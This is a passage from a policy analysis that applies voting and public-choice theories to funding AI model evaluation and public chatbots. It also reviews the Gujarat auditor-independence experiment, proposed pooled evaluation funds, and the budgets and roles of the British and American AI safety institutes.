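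A public chatbot falls between these two models because each question goes to one service or another, but a person can use a public chatbot for homework help and pay for a commercial one at work. In both models, high earners have little reason to pay for a public chatbot. The top-up result also suggests that a vote to ban commercial chatbots in favour of a public one would be hard to win.

A government could instead give people a voucher to spend on a commercial service. In their paper on school vouchers, Epple and Romano show that people who stay in the public system may support a small one. If the state spends £100 on each user of a public service and offers a £40 voucher to anyone who leaves, each departure frees £60 for those who remain. But the state must also give £40 to everyone who was already using a commercial service. In Epple and Romano's calculations, voters choose no voucher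 when incomes are distributed as in the United States as a whole, but they do choose one when the spread of incomes is narrower, as in Douglas County, Colorado.

### How well the voting models fit

Some evidence from real votes supports the idea that the pivotal voter has a below-median income. *Is the Median Voter Decisive?* (Brunner and Ross, 2009) compares two Californian referendums, held eight months apart in 2000, on lowering the two-thirds majority then required for local school borrowing. The first proposal, to lower it to 50 per cent, failed with 48.7 per cent of the vote. The second, to lower it to 55 per cent, passed with 53.3 per cent.

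If demand for school spending rises with income, the voter with the median income should be decisive under a 50 per cent rule, and the voter at the 45th percentile under a 55 per cent rule. The income gap between those two voters should then predict how much a district's support changed from one referendum to the other. Brunner and Ross found that it did, but that the gap between the 40th and 35th percentiles predicted the change better, and that the first gap added no predictive power once they included the second. People voted as if the decisive voter had an income well below the median.

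This finding fits a coalition of poor and rich voters, but private schooling probably explains little of it, because only about 3 per cent of Californian households had a child in a private school. Brunner and Ross put more weight on older voters with no children at school, who also have little use for school spending.

Li, Mao and colleagues (2023) found a similar pattern with Pennsylvania's golf courses. Municipalities were less likely to own a course if most of their voters had low incomes or if most had high incomes. Golf is more like chatbots than schooling is, in that the benefits go almost entirely to the player.

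These models are weakest in their assumptions about the rich. *Support for public provision of a private good with top-up and opt-out* (Buckley, Cuff and colleagues, 2015) tested the models in a laboratory with 100 participants in groups of five. In each round, participants received incomes of 125 to 1,500 laboratory dollars and proposed a tax rate for a shared fund, and the median proposal took effect. Under the chosen payoffs, the median earner should be pivotal, so the experiment tested whether people vote for their own gain, not whether rich and poor unite against the middle.

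When participants could only top up, the average tax rate was close to the predicted 56.4 per cent. When they could opt out, the predicted rate fell to 26.5 per cent, because a higher rate would bring the richest member back into the public system and more people would share the money. The actual rate was 54.6 per cent. In both cases, participants with the two highest incomes proposed higher taxes than self-interest would justify. Loyalty to public schools or hospitals cannot explain this, because the instructions mentioned only investment funds.

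Surveys suggest the same generosity outside the laboratory. *Social Status Concerns and the Political Economy of Publicly Provided Private Goods* (Friedrichsen, König and Lausen, 2019) reports that 58 per cent of the richest quarter of Americans wanted the government to spend more on education, as did 72 per cent of the richest quarter in Britain. In a 2001 British survey, over two thirds of respondents who had used private schools favoured adding 1 per cent to their income tax to pay for public education.

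Friedrichsen and colleagues explain this by social status. A better public school attracts middle-income families, which makes private schools more exclusive, and some rich parents will pay taxes for that. Status depends on other people noticing which service someone uses, and neighbours seldom know which chatbot someone talks to, so it probably matters little here. High earners are more likely to be moved by concern for poorer users or by the wish to live among people whose chatbots have good safeguards. The voting models leave out both motives, and each would make high earners more favourable to a public chatbot than the illustration implies.

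The opt-out model also does not easily explain public services that only a minority uses. If people vote purely for their own benefit, a service can win a vote only if a majority uses it, yet Friedrichsen and colleagues note that only about 17 per cent of people in Britain live in social housing. *Public Education for the Minority, Private Education for the Majority* (2004) offers an explanation based on party politics. A service for a minority is cheap, so a party of the poor can offer it to rich voters as a compromise that keeps taxes low. This account may fit a public chatbot better than the opt-out model does, because most people already have a commercial chatbot they could keep using.

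### Redistribution through a basic service

Poor and rich voters can also have opposite interests in a basic public service. *Public provision of private goods and the redistribution of income* (Besley and Coate, 1991) shows how a government can help the poor without finding out who is poor. It offers everyone a free service of basic quality and charges everyone the same tax. Richer people want something better and buy it privately, so their taxes pay for a service they don't use.

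Suppose that 60 people in a town of 100 are poor and that a public service costs £10 per user. If only the poor use it, the total cost is £600 and everyone pays £6 in tax. A poor person gets a £10 service for £6, and a rich person pays £6 for a service they don't use. This redistribution depends on the service's quality. If the quality is too low, the poor will buy privately instead. If it is so high that the rich use the service too, everyone pays £10 in tax for a £10 service and nothing is redistributed.

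The method wastes some money because poor people might prefer a different quality from the one provided. Gahvari and de Mattos (2004), in *Conditional cash transfers, public provision of private goods, and income redistribution*, explain that this loss disappears only at the quality the poor would have chosen if they had received the cash value of their net gain. Besley and Coate accept the loss in exchange for not having to check incomes. Gahvari and de Mattos show that a government can avoid the loss by attaching a cash payment or charge to the service, which lets it adjust the size of the transfer separately from the quality.

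Besides low quality, Currie and Gahvari (2008), in *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind*, list other ways to put off the rich, including long application forms and the stigma of accepting help. All of these methods work only if the inconvenience bothers the rich more than the poor. A VoxEU column on the welfare state suggests that large-scale examples may be hard to find.

A slow or limited public chatbot might sort users in this way, but free commercial chatbots make the method less effective because a poor household that can already use a basic one gains little from another. The public chatbot would also have to be slower or less capable without having weaker safeguards for other people.

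Paternalism is another reason to provide a service instead of cash. Currie and Gahvari describe work by Casey Mulligan and Tomas Philipson, who ask why the American state taxes poor people and then gives them benefits in kind. This makes little sense if the aim is only to move money, but more sense if taxpayers want poor people to consume more of certain things, such as medical care. Voters who worry about children using badly designed chatbots might back a safe public one for this reason, even if its intended users would rather have the cash.

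### Why evaluation is different

Besley and Coate's method of redistribution fails for AI evaluation because nobody can opt out. The method relies on quality being low enough that the rich go elsewhere while still paying tax for the public service. With evaluation and an equal tax, everyone would pay the same amount and receive the same testing, so the poor would receive no transfer from the rich.

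The coalition of poor and rich against the middle breaks up for the same reason. In the illustration, banning private purchases raised the high group's preferred tax rate from zero to 13.5 per cent, more than twice the middle group's. Testing resembles this case, except that users don't have to divide the money among themselves. A given tax therefore buys more for each user, which changes the rates people want but not their order. If the price elasticity were larger than the income elasticity, the order would reverse and low earners would want to spend the most. Either way, the median earner is pivotal.

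High earners should therefore favour public testing much more than they favour a public chatbot. This prediction is weaker under a progressive tax, which charges them more than their proportional share, or if they can protect themselves in other ways, as a large bank can by hiring its own security researchers.

People who want more testing than the state provides can donate to an evaluator. *Collective Choice and Voluntary Provision of Public Goods* (Epple and Romano, 2003) models voters who set a tax for a public good and also decide whether to permit private contributions. In the model, a majority always permits them, even though this can reduce the total amount of the good. Donations to evaluators could have this effect if voters respond by supporting a smaller public budget.

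Votes on environmental protection are a useful comparison because cleaner air also benefits people who didn't pay for it. Kahn and Matsusaka's *Demand for Environmental Goods* examined 16 Californian ballot measures. People with average incomes wanted more environmental protection as their incomes rose, but people with high incomes wanted less of some kinds, at least when the state supplied them. High earners therefore may not always want the most of a shared good. Support also depended on how much income a measure would cost people in industries such as construction, farming and forestry. Together, voters' incomes and these costs explained most of the voting.

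Few countries will ever hold a referendum on testing AI models, so officials and legislators will usually settle the matter. A £10 million round of tests costs each of Britain's 60-odd million residents about 17 pence, which is too little to decide how anyone votes in a general election. The people who contact officials and legislators about testing will mostly be those with more money at stake.

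### Small groups and large ones

Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) explains why a small group can defeat a much larger public. Political influence is a public good for the group that benefits from it. A tax break for steelmakers helps every steelmaker, including those that did nothing to win it, so each has a reason to let the others do the lobbying. In a small group, one member may gain enough to lobby alone, but a large group usually needs an extra reward for members who contribute, such as the insurance or legal help that trade unions offer.

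Suppose a testing programme would cost each of five AI companies £2 million a year, and a £1 million campaign would certainly stop it. Any one of the companies could pay for the whole campaign and still be £1 million better off after a year. A resident who gains 50 pence from the testing would not spend an afternoon defending it.

Olson's theory has difficulty explaining large groups that do organise, such as the environmental and civil rights movements. Some members join because they believe in the cause, and others do not have to pay because someone else does. The political scientist Jack Walker found in 1983 that many American citizens' groups had started with money from foundations, wealthy individuals or the government. AI safety groups could overcome the free-rider problem in the same way, although their positions might then depend on a few donors. The theory is also better at predicting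 which groups will act than what they will ask for. For example, five companies may all lobby, but two could want strict testing because they expect to pass it more easily than the other three.

George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that industries seek regulation that protects them from competition. Politicians need votes and campaign money, and an organised industry can supply both. In return it may want subsidies, limits on new competitors or restrictions on substitute products. This theory, known as regulatory capture, implies that established AI companies would favour rules with high fixed costs. A £1 million audit takes 0.2 per cent of annual revenue from a company that earns £500 million, but 10 per cent from one that earns £10 million.

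Capture can also happen without any change in the law. A government evaluator that gets models through voluntary agreements has to stay on good terms with the companies that supply them. Its staff may hope to work for those companies later, and most of what it knows about a new model will come from the developer.

The deregulation of American airlines and trucking around 1980 counts heavily against the simple version of Stigler's theory. Most established companies opposed it, and they lost decades-old protections. Sam Peltzman revised the theory in 1976. In his version, politicians balance the industry's support against the anger of consumers, and no group gets everything it wants. This is more plausible but harder to test, because almost any compromise is consistent with some balance of pressures. The Illinois audit law illustrates the difficulty. It exempts smaller companies, which is the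 opposite of what we would expect under Stigler's theory if the largest developers had written it, but is consistent with Peltzman's.

### Who gains and who pays

The political scientist James Q. Wilson thought no single theory of lobbying could cover every policy. In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), he sorted policies into four categories by whether the costs fall on a few people or on many, and whether the benefits do, because people with a large stake are easier to organise. The table applies these categories to safety-relevant AI.

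| | Many people gain | A few gain |
|---|---|---|
| **Many people pay** | Majoritarian politics: taxes fund a government evaluator | Client politics: taxes fund contracts for a few evaluation firms or chatbot operators |
| **A few pay** | Entrepreneurial politics: fees on the largest developers fund public testing | Interest-group politics: developers must buy audits from a few licensed firms |

Client politics is the easiest kind to win, because those who gain will lobby and those who pay will hardly notice. Paying private companies to run a government chatbot is an example. Entrepreneurial politics is the hardest, because a few companies will fight the policy and its beneficiaries are scattered. Such policies tend to pass only when a politician or campaigner champions them, often after a scandal or disaster has drawn attention to the problem. A pooled fund that charges developers for testing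 falls into this category, so under Wilson's scheme it should be harder to enact than a tax-funded evaluator doing the same work.

It is often unclear which of Wilson's categories a policy belongs in. A government evaluator looks majoritarian to a taxpayer, but it might also look like client politics because its staff and contractors benefit from the funding. Lobbyists try to change these perceptions, for example by claiming that a fee on five developers will raise prices for everyone. An analyst who picks the category after seeing the outcome can always make Wilson's scheme fit, so a fair test would classify each bill before looking at who supported it.

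Policies can also attract alliances between people with very different motives. In a 1983 article, the economist Bruce Yandle called these alliances "bootleggers and Baptists", after the supporters of laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists campaigned for the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could please both groups while mentioning only the Baptists.

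In AI policy, the Baptists could be safety campaigners, and the bootleggers could be evaluation firms that want customers or large developers that want to burden smaller rivals. The alliance makes each side more effective, since the campaigners supply a public reason and the companies supply money and expertise. It may also change the content of a law, because campaigners who care mainly that testing happens might accept a licensing system that also keeps new evaluators out.

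Yandle's theory is easy to abuse because nearly every law benefits some company, and benefiting from a law does not show that the company influenced it. More convincing evidence comes from details that serve the company and do nothing for the moral cause. *Clean Coal/Dirty Air* (Bruce Ackerman and William Hassler, 1981) describes how American law came to require new power stations to install expensive equipment for cleaning their smoke, even where burning cleaner coal would have been cheaper. Environmentalists and eastern mining companies, whose coal was dirty, both supported the rule. An AI law would deserve similar suspicion if it made every developer buy a costly type of test that only the largest companies had asked for.

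### Agencies that seek larger budgets

Government evaluators have interests too. William Niskanen's *Bureaucracy and Representative Government* (1971) assumes that officials want larger budgets because pay, promotion and influence tend to grow with them. An agency knows what its work costs, while the legislature usually doesn't. If no one else can do the work, the agency can offer the legislature one large programme to accept or reject.

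In an invented example, each round of model testing costs £60,000. The first round is worth just under £100,000 to the legislature, and each further round is worth £1,000 less than the one before. The legislature should buy 40 rounds, since the next would be worth less than it costs. These 40 rounds are worth £3.2 million and cost £2.4 million, for a net benefit of £800,000. But an agency that wanted the largest budget it could get would propose 80 rounds, which are worth £4.8 million and cost the same amount. If the legislature had to choose between this programme and none, it would be no worse off accepting it, but it would forgo the £800,000 net benefit of buying only 40 rounds.

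Legislatures have more power than this. They can ask what 40 rounds would cost, compare the answer with a private evaluator's price, or cut the budget next year. Niskanen's account of what officials want is also doubtful. Patrick Dunleavy argued in *Democracy, Bureaucracy and Public Choice* (1991) that senior officials often prefer interesting work in a small, prestigious team to managing a large budget. If so, the head of an AI evaluator might be happy to give routine tests to contractors and keep the search for new dangers, which is close to what Hart and colleagues' model of contracting recommends. Niskanen himself later put more emphasis on the money left over after an agency has done its required work than on the total budget, which implies that the agency would run too few tests for its money rather than too many.

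Niskanen's agency also had better information than anyone it dealt with, whereas a government evaluator usually knows less about an AI model than the company that built it. The evaluator may ask for more money for that reason alone, and its request would look the same as one from an agency that only wanted to grow.

### Predictions by group

The theories differ enough to give separate predictions for evaluation and for public chatbots. The predictions about low, middle and high earners assume that people vote for their own benefit, that a flat tax pays for the service and that richer users want a higher tax rate. Surveys that mention the cost can test these predictions. Bills and lobbying records are a better test of the predictions about organisations, which depend on the theories of Olson, Stigler, Yandle and Niskanen. A single company or campaigner that breaks the pattern would be weak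 evidence against a prediction, so each finding in the last column concerns most of the group.

| Group | Evaluation | Public chatbot | Finding that would refute the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier labs | Want taxpayers to pay and want to keep their choice of evaluator; accept costly rules that also bind smaller rivals | Oppose a state-run competitor; welcome subsidies for their own models | They campaign for a fund that charges only the largest labs and assigns their evaluators |
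| Smaller developers | Want tax funding or an exemption | Support one that buys models from them | They support compulsory tests at their own expense, with no exemption |
| Evaluation firms | Want compulsory private audits and strict licensing | Have little interest beyond contracts to test it | They support free state testing that would replace their paid work |
| Agencies | Ask for larger budgets and wider powers | Want to run it themselves | They offer to give up core work along with the budget for it |
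| Low earners | Want some, but less than middle earners do | Want a modest one | They want to spend more than middle earners on either service |
| Middle earners | Want more than low earners and less than high earners | Want to spend the most | Low or high earners want to spend more than they do on a public chatbot |
| High earners | Want to spend the most | Oppose it if they pay for a commercial one | Those who pay for a commercial chatbot support the tax as strongly as middle earners do |
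| Safety campaigners | Support strict testing even when large companies profit from it | Support one with strong safeguards, whoever runs it | They abandon strict testing rules once large companies stand to profit |

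## Experimental evidence on who should choose and pay the evaluator

Evaluators that depend on developers for repeat business have a reason to be lenient. The best evidence on how much such dependence distorts results comes from a field experiment in India, which changed who picked and paid the pollution auditors of several hundred factories.

### Why leniency wins business

Suppose an evaluator that honestly reports bad results would lose future business worth R, from that client and from others who want leniency. A false report has a chance q of being exposed, which would cost the evaluator L in penalties and lost work. An evaluator that cares only about money will lie if R is greater than q × L. If R is £300,000 and L is £1 million, lying pays unless the chance of exposure is at least 30 per cent.

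Few evaluators would deliberately reason this way, but *Frontier AI Auditing* points out that the bias can be unconscious. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* warns that many AI assessors are small enough to become financially dependent on the companies they assess. Even unpaid evaluators need a developer's permission to test its next model.

The term "issuer-pays" comes from credit ratings, which are also the best-known case of the model failing. Kalkar and colleagues recount that before the 2008 financial crisis, a bank that did not get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Agencies gave top ratings to securities backed by risky mortgages, investors relied on the ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

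The agencies might have honestly misjudged the housing market, so the collapse alone doesn't prove that the payments caused the errors. *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites two comparisons that give stronger evidence. One study compared two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency probably had more business at stake. Another study found that a single agency's internal monitoring team judged complex debt securities more accurately than its business-oriented ratings team, which suggests that the agency knew more than it disclosed in its ratings. Neither study was an experiment, so other differences between the agencies or teams could explain part of the results.

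### The Gujarat experiment

Since 1996, factories with high pollution potential in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire auditors, who measure their emissions in three seasons each year and report to the state regulator. Auditors needed technical qualifications and a new certificate every two years, could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. But plants typically paid about 24,000 rupees ($480) for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant cost roughly 40,000. At that price, many auditors were probably not taking all the required measurements.

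Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator on a two-year trial that began in 2009. It covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 plants to a new system and left the other 240 in the old one.

In the new system, the researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor that the plant could not replace. A central pool paid every auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees per plant, whatever the report said. Engineering colleges repeated a random fifth of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks, during unannounced visits that Duflo and colleagues call back-checks.

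In the second year, the researchers also tied pay to accuracy, which they measured by comparing each auditor's readings with the back-checks. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. This kept the average fee at 45,000.

Near the end of the trial, the colleges also repeated readings at a sample of plants in the old system and found widespread false reporting. Auditors there reported that 93 per cent of plants met the limit for airborne particles, but 59 per cent of the repeat readings were above it. The auditors put 73 per cent of plants just below the limit, at 75 to 100 per cent of it, but only 19 per cent of the repeat readings fell in that range. Careless measurement would have scattered the errors more widely, so the auditors seem to have chosen numbers that were legal but not suspiciously good.

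Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system falsely reported about 29 per cent of readings as legal. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80 per cent. Some false reporting continued, since auditors still reported 39 per cent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 per cent in the back-checks.

Better auditors joining the new system cannot explain the improvement. Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports across the two systems and found that readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the new one.

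Plants in the new system also polluted less than plants in the old one, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). Water pollution fell by 0.30 standard deviations, while the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty plants in the old system account for part of the difference. When the researchers capped the highest 1 per cent of readings, the overall reduction shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, but they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

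The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed, because the reductions came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the greatest risk of penalties if auditors reported honestly. The regulator issued a closure notice or cut off utilities in more than 70 per cent of cases where pollution was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10 per cent of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit. Honest auditing reduced pollution where the regulator was ready to act on the results.

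Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits worth $7,300. The benefit figure relies on strong assumptions about the harm pollution does.

### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment introduced the reforms together, and its sample was too small to test each one separately. The reforms probably depended on one another. Random assignment removes R, the future business that an honest auditor would lose, but a plant can still offer a bribe. Back-checks raise q, the chance of exposure. A generous fee raises L, because an auditor has more to lose from exclusion. An auditor could take the higher fee and still invent readings if there were no back-checks, and a reputation for leniency would still attract clients if assignment were not random.

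Some evidence suggests that the accuracy bonus had a separate effect. When it began, reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one, even though pollution there had been falling. Something else could have changed at the same time, so this evidence is weaker than the main comparison. If the bonus caused the jump, auditors had still been misreporting a good deal after the change in who chose and paid them.

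The experiment also avoided a problem that a permanent scheme would face, because the researchers raised the money for the central pool and assigned the auditors themselves. No industry levy paid for the scheme, and no official had to resist lobbying over who got the work. Duflo and colleagues add that the effects might weaken after two years, for instance if the people doing back-checks began to collude with auditors.

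Gujarat adopted much of the scheme. In 2015 the regulator changed its rules to require random assignment, according to *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* by J-PAL, the research network behind the trial. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* reports that the new rules also require checks on auditors' work. Auditors now receive a predetermined fee, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* by 3ie, which helped fund the study. The adoption makes the scheme look politically feasible, but it is not evidence that the gains lasted.

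### Private auditors and state inspectors

The auditors were private firms in both systems, yet they began to report much more honestly. An evaluator's independence may therefore depend more on who chooses, pays and checks it than on whether it is part of the government. People who distrust evaluators hired by AI companies could support a different payment rule instead of a larger government evaluator.

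The experiment did not compare private auditors with state employees doing the same job. The closest comparison is a parallel trial that increased state inspections. Recently retired staff of the regulator carried out the extra visits, which raised the average from about two a year to four, according to the researchers' report to their funder, *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013). *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports that the plants complied only slightly more often as a result.

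This does not show that public inspectors are worse than private ones, because the trial assigned the extra visits at random. The regulator normally concentrates on plants it expects to be dirty, visiting some up to ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate that inspections chosen by the regulator reduce pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This suggests that a government AI evaluator would benefit more from being free to pursue suspicious cases than from having to test every model equally.

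The success of the private audits also depended on the state, which required them and punished violations. And the auditors' work was unusually easy to check. Hart and colleagues' model of contracting favours private supply when the buyer can specify and verify quality, and the back-checks allowed the researchers to do both.

### How AI evaluation differs

Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, but only a handful of companies develop the most capable AI models. *Frontier AI Auditing* estimated in January 2026 that specialist safety evaluators and government institutes employed a few hundred people on this work. Many evaluators also specialise. Apollo Research, for example, focuses on deception, and SecureBio on biological risks. If only one organisation can test properly for a particular danger, the evaluator for that danger cannot be chosen at random.

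Evaluators and developers also tend to share social networks and hold similar views about AI risk, according to research cited by Kalkar and colleagues. *Frontier AI Auditing* reports that many experts own shares in AI companies, so excluding all of them could leave too few qualified people. A pooled fund would not change what these people believe or own, so it would also need evaluators from a wider range of backgrounds and separate rules on shareholdings.

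Measurement is a harder problem. Auditors in Gujarat measured a fixed list of pollutants by standard methods and compared the results with legal limits. AI evaluators disagree about which threats to test for, how to score the results and what counts as a pass. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns that small differences in the model version or test settings can substantially change the findings. If a second evaluator reached a different conclusion, it would often be unclear whether the first had been lenient or had used another method. Repeat tests would therefore be unlikely to expose a lenient evaluator, even if a fund paid for many of them.

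An accuracy bonus would be even riskier because, without a trusted measure of the truth, it could reward evaluators for agreeing with each other. Kalkar and colleagues also reject paying evaluators for each fault they find, because this would encourage exaggeration.

Back-checks could work for routine tests. A developer could preserve the exact model version the first evaluator used, and a second team could repeat the same tasks with the same settings. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests having a separate auditor with equivalent access redo some audits to check their quality. Open-ended searches for new dangers would be much harder to check, because a skilled team might find a problem that an equally honest team had missed.

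Developers also control what evaluators can see. Kalkar and colleagues propose letting an arbitrator make binding decisions in disputes over access, and letting evaluators report that they had too little evidence to reach a conclusion, so a developer could not pass by withholding information. Gujarat shows why such rules matter, because between 26 and 36 per cent of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the new payment system made no clear difference. Some of these plants had closed or did not qualify, but others risked a penalty by not filing.

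An AI evaluator may need months to understand a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments should last longer than a year where it is expensive for auditors to learn about a client. Longer assignments would save money but give evaluators and developers more time to become close.

### Designs for separating payment from choice

Kalkar and colleagues propose a pooled fund that would adapt the central idea of the Gujarat reform to AI. Companies would pay in advance, with fees based on how much evaluation their models needed. Evaluators would bid for each job by submitting a detailed plan. The fund's administrator would discard technically inadequate bids before comparing costs, then either rotate the work among qualified evaluators or choose one competitively. A company could object to an evaluator with a documented conflict of interest or a gap in its qualifications, but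 could not choose a replacement.

Bidding suits jobs that vary greatly in difficulty, but unlike the flat fee in Gujarat, it could reward evaluators that skimp on testing to bid low. Kalkar and colleagues partly address this by proposing quality reviews that affect future assignments and a protected reserve to pay for repeat tests. Neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto those tests.

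*Frontier AI Auditing* proposes rules that could apply while developers still hire their own auditors, as they do under the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. Payment could not depend on the audit's result, as under the Illinois law. Lead auditors could not directly own shares in the company they audited, and people moving between developers and auditors would have to wait before working on certain audits. Audit firms would also have to separate auditing from consulting and avoid relying heavily on one client. Other professions often become concerned when a client supplies 10 or 15 per cent of a firm's fees. An AI auditor whose five clients paid equal fees would get 20 per cent from each, and *Frontier AI Auditing* accepts that the threshold may need to be higher in this field.

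These rules would reduce an auditor's loyalty to one company, but every client would still be free to hire someone more lenient. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls for progress on other payment models by the end of 2026. It lists payment by insurers, funds run by regulators, industry levies and fees from business customers, but recommends none of them because evidence is so scarce. Insurers have a strong interest in accurate results, but only for losses they would have to cover.

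The table compares these proposals with the Gujarat trial and with three existing systems that Kalkar and colleagues use as models.

| System | Who picks the reviewer | Who pays | Main remaining pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat trial | Researchers, at random | Research funds | Bribes from individual plants |
| US company audits, overseen by the PCAOB | The audited company | The audited company, plus a compulsory fee for the overseer | Auditors want repeat business |
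| US drug review | Nobody; a public agency does the review | Drug companies, through fees | The agency relies on fees from the industry it judges |
| UK skilled-person reviews | The financial regulator or the firm under review | The firm under review | Reviewers want repeat business if the firm picks them |
| Kalkar and colleagues' fund | The fund's administrator | AI companies, through compulsory fees | The whole budget comes from the industry |
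| Rules in *Frontier AI Auditing* | The developer | The developer, for now | Auditors want repeat business |

### Do fees make reviewers dependent?

A pooled fund frees an evaluator from depending on any one company, but the industry as a whole still pays for its work. The objection is that evaluators may become reluctant to upset the industry. This differs from the issuer-pays problem because no company can punish an evaluator by taking its business elsewhere. To put pressure on an evaluator, companies would have to act together, for example by lobbying for lower fees or a more sympathetic administrator.

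The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which Congress created in 2002 after accounting scandals at Enron and other companies, is fairly well protected from this pressure. Listed companies and securities dealers must pay its fees or face legal action, and the US financial markets regulator oversees its funding. But the PCAOB inspects auditors and does not assign them to listed companies, which still choose and pay their own. Congress also did not adopt a proposal to make companies change auditors regularly. The PCAOB is a precedent for collecting compulsory fees and supervising evaluators, but not for the most important part of the proposed fund.

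Drug manufacturers have less control over who evaluates them, since they cannot take an application to a more lenient American agency. Since 1992, they have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. The objection to company funding is also strongest here, because the agency that benefits from the fees decides whether a drug is safe enough to sell. Companies that pay fees could press it for quicker decisions even if they could not buy favourable ones. Kalkar and colleagues do not examine whether the fees have affected the agency's judgements, so the precedent shows that an industry can pay for a public review, but not that the reviewers remain independent.

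In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority can order a "skilled person" review of a financial firm at the firm's expense. The authority may appoint the reviewer itself, so that the firm pays for the review but doesn't choose who conducts it. If the firm appoints the reviewer, the reviewer has a reason to please the firm, although the regulator has still ordered the review. An AI law based on this model would be much stronger if the regulator always appointed the reviewer.

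Voluntary funding offers the least protection. Meta put an initial $130 million in a trust for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions on users' posts. Meta could not take this money back, but the board still relies on the company for more when the money runs out. An AI evaluator funded by a similar trust could be honest about the current model and still worry about its next grant.

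Kalkar and colleagues' fund is designed to limit its dependence on the companies that finance it. A publicly accountable body would approve the fees and budget, and advance payments and reserves would make it harder for companies to threaten to cut funding suddenly. The administrator would pay for completed work without needing to see the findings, so a harsh report could not directly affect an evaluator's payment.

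The small number of developers remains a weakness. If three companies supplied most of the fees, losing one could force the fund to cut its work, and its administrator might hesitate to support an evaluation that could put a large contributor out of business. Because evaluators would depend on the fees, they would also all benefit from more compulsory testing, whether or not it was useful, which could lead to too much of it.

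Adding public money would make the evaluator's budget depend less on how well a few companies do. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from both the US government and vehicle manufacturers, and uses separate committees to keep its funders out of the evaluation of research. Full tax funding would reduce the dependence further, but developers could still influence the evaluator by lobbying the legislature over its budget, just as they can lobby over a fee.

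## Government evaluators beside private ones

A tax-funded evaluator doesn't need fees from the companies it judges, but it depends on a government willing to fund it and listen to it. Britain's AISI and America's CAISI do similar work, and neither can legally make a company hand over a model, but 2026 went very differently for the two.

### Two institutes with similar origins

Britain and the United States each set up an AI Safety Institute in 2023. The American institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in 2024 for access to new models before and after release, according to SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute*. Anthropic had already let the British institute test a model before release, and the British institute shared its results with the American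 one.

Both governments later dropped "safety" from their institutes' names. The American institute became CAISI. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) gives its latest name as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which uses the Trump administration's preferred term for AI.

The science and technology department, DSIT (2025), planned to give AISI £66 million in 2025–26 and £60 million in each of the next four years, expecting this to maintain the institute's existing work. The government added £120 million in its October 2026 Budget, amid what AFP's *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* describes as growing concern over the cyber risks of advanced AI. If it spreads the new money evenly over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year.

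CAISI received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also counts half of a two-year, $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, which brings the total to about $15 million.

These two ways of counting probably explain why press accounts disagree about the gap. Transformer reports that AISI has almost six times CAISI's funding, which matches a comparison of £66 million with $15 million at $1.33 to the pound. WSOC-TV reports a ratio of about eight to one, which matches £60 million and $10 million at the same rate. A trade association claimed, in a statement published by Senator Todd Young's office, that AISI had ten times CAISI's funding and ten times its staff. The official budgets show a smaller funding gap,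 and Transformer puts the staffing gap at a little over three to one.

In mid-November 2026, Congress had still not settled CAISI's budget for fiscal 2027, which began in October. By then the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) had a draft bill ready for its members to consider. *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies, 2027*, a summary of the bill by the committee's Republicans, lists $1.1 billion for NIST as a whole but no separate amount for CAISI. The House version would put $725 million into NIST's research account, according to House Appropriations Committee Democrats. Another House bill, H.R. 9363, would authorise $20 million a year for CAISI, but Congress would still have to appropriate the money.

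| | AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|
| Place in government | Directorate of the science and technology department | Office within NIST, in the Commerce Department |
| Budget | £60 million in 2026–27, with another £120 million promised | $10 million in fiscal 2026, plus about $5 million from a loan |
| Staff | More than 100 technical staff | Less than a third of AISI's total |
| Power to demand a model | None | None |
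| Access | Voluntary agreements with the major developers | Voluntary agreements with several developers |
| Publication | Regular reports and free testing software | The administration stopped its model assessments in June 2026 |
| Effect on decisions | Advises the prime minister but does not control releases | Little influence on the main release decisions of 2026 |

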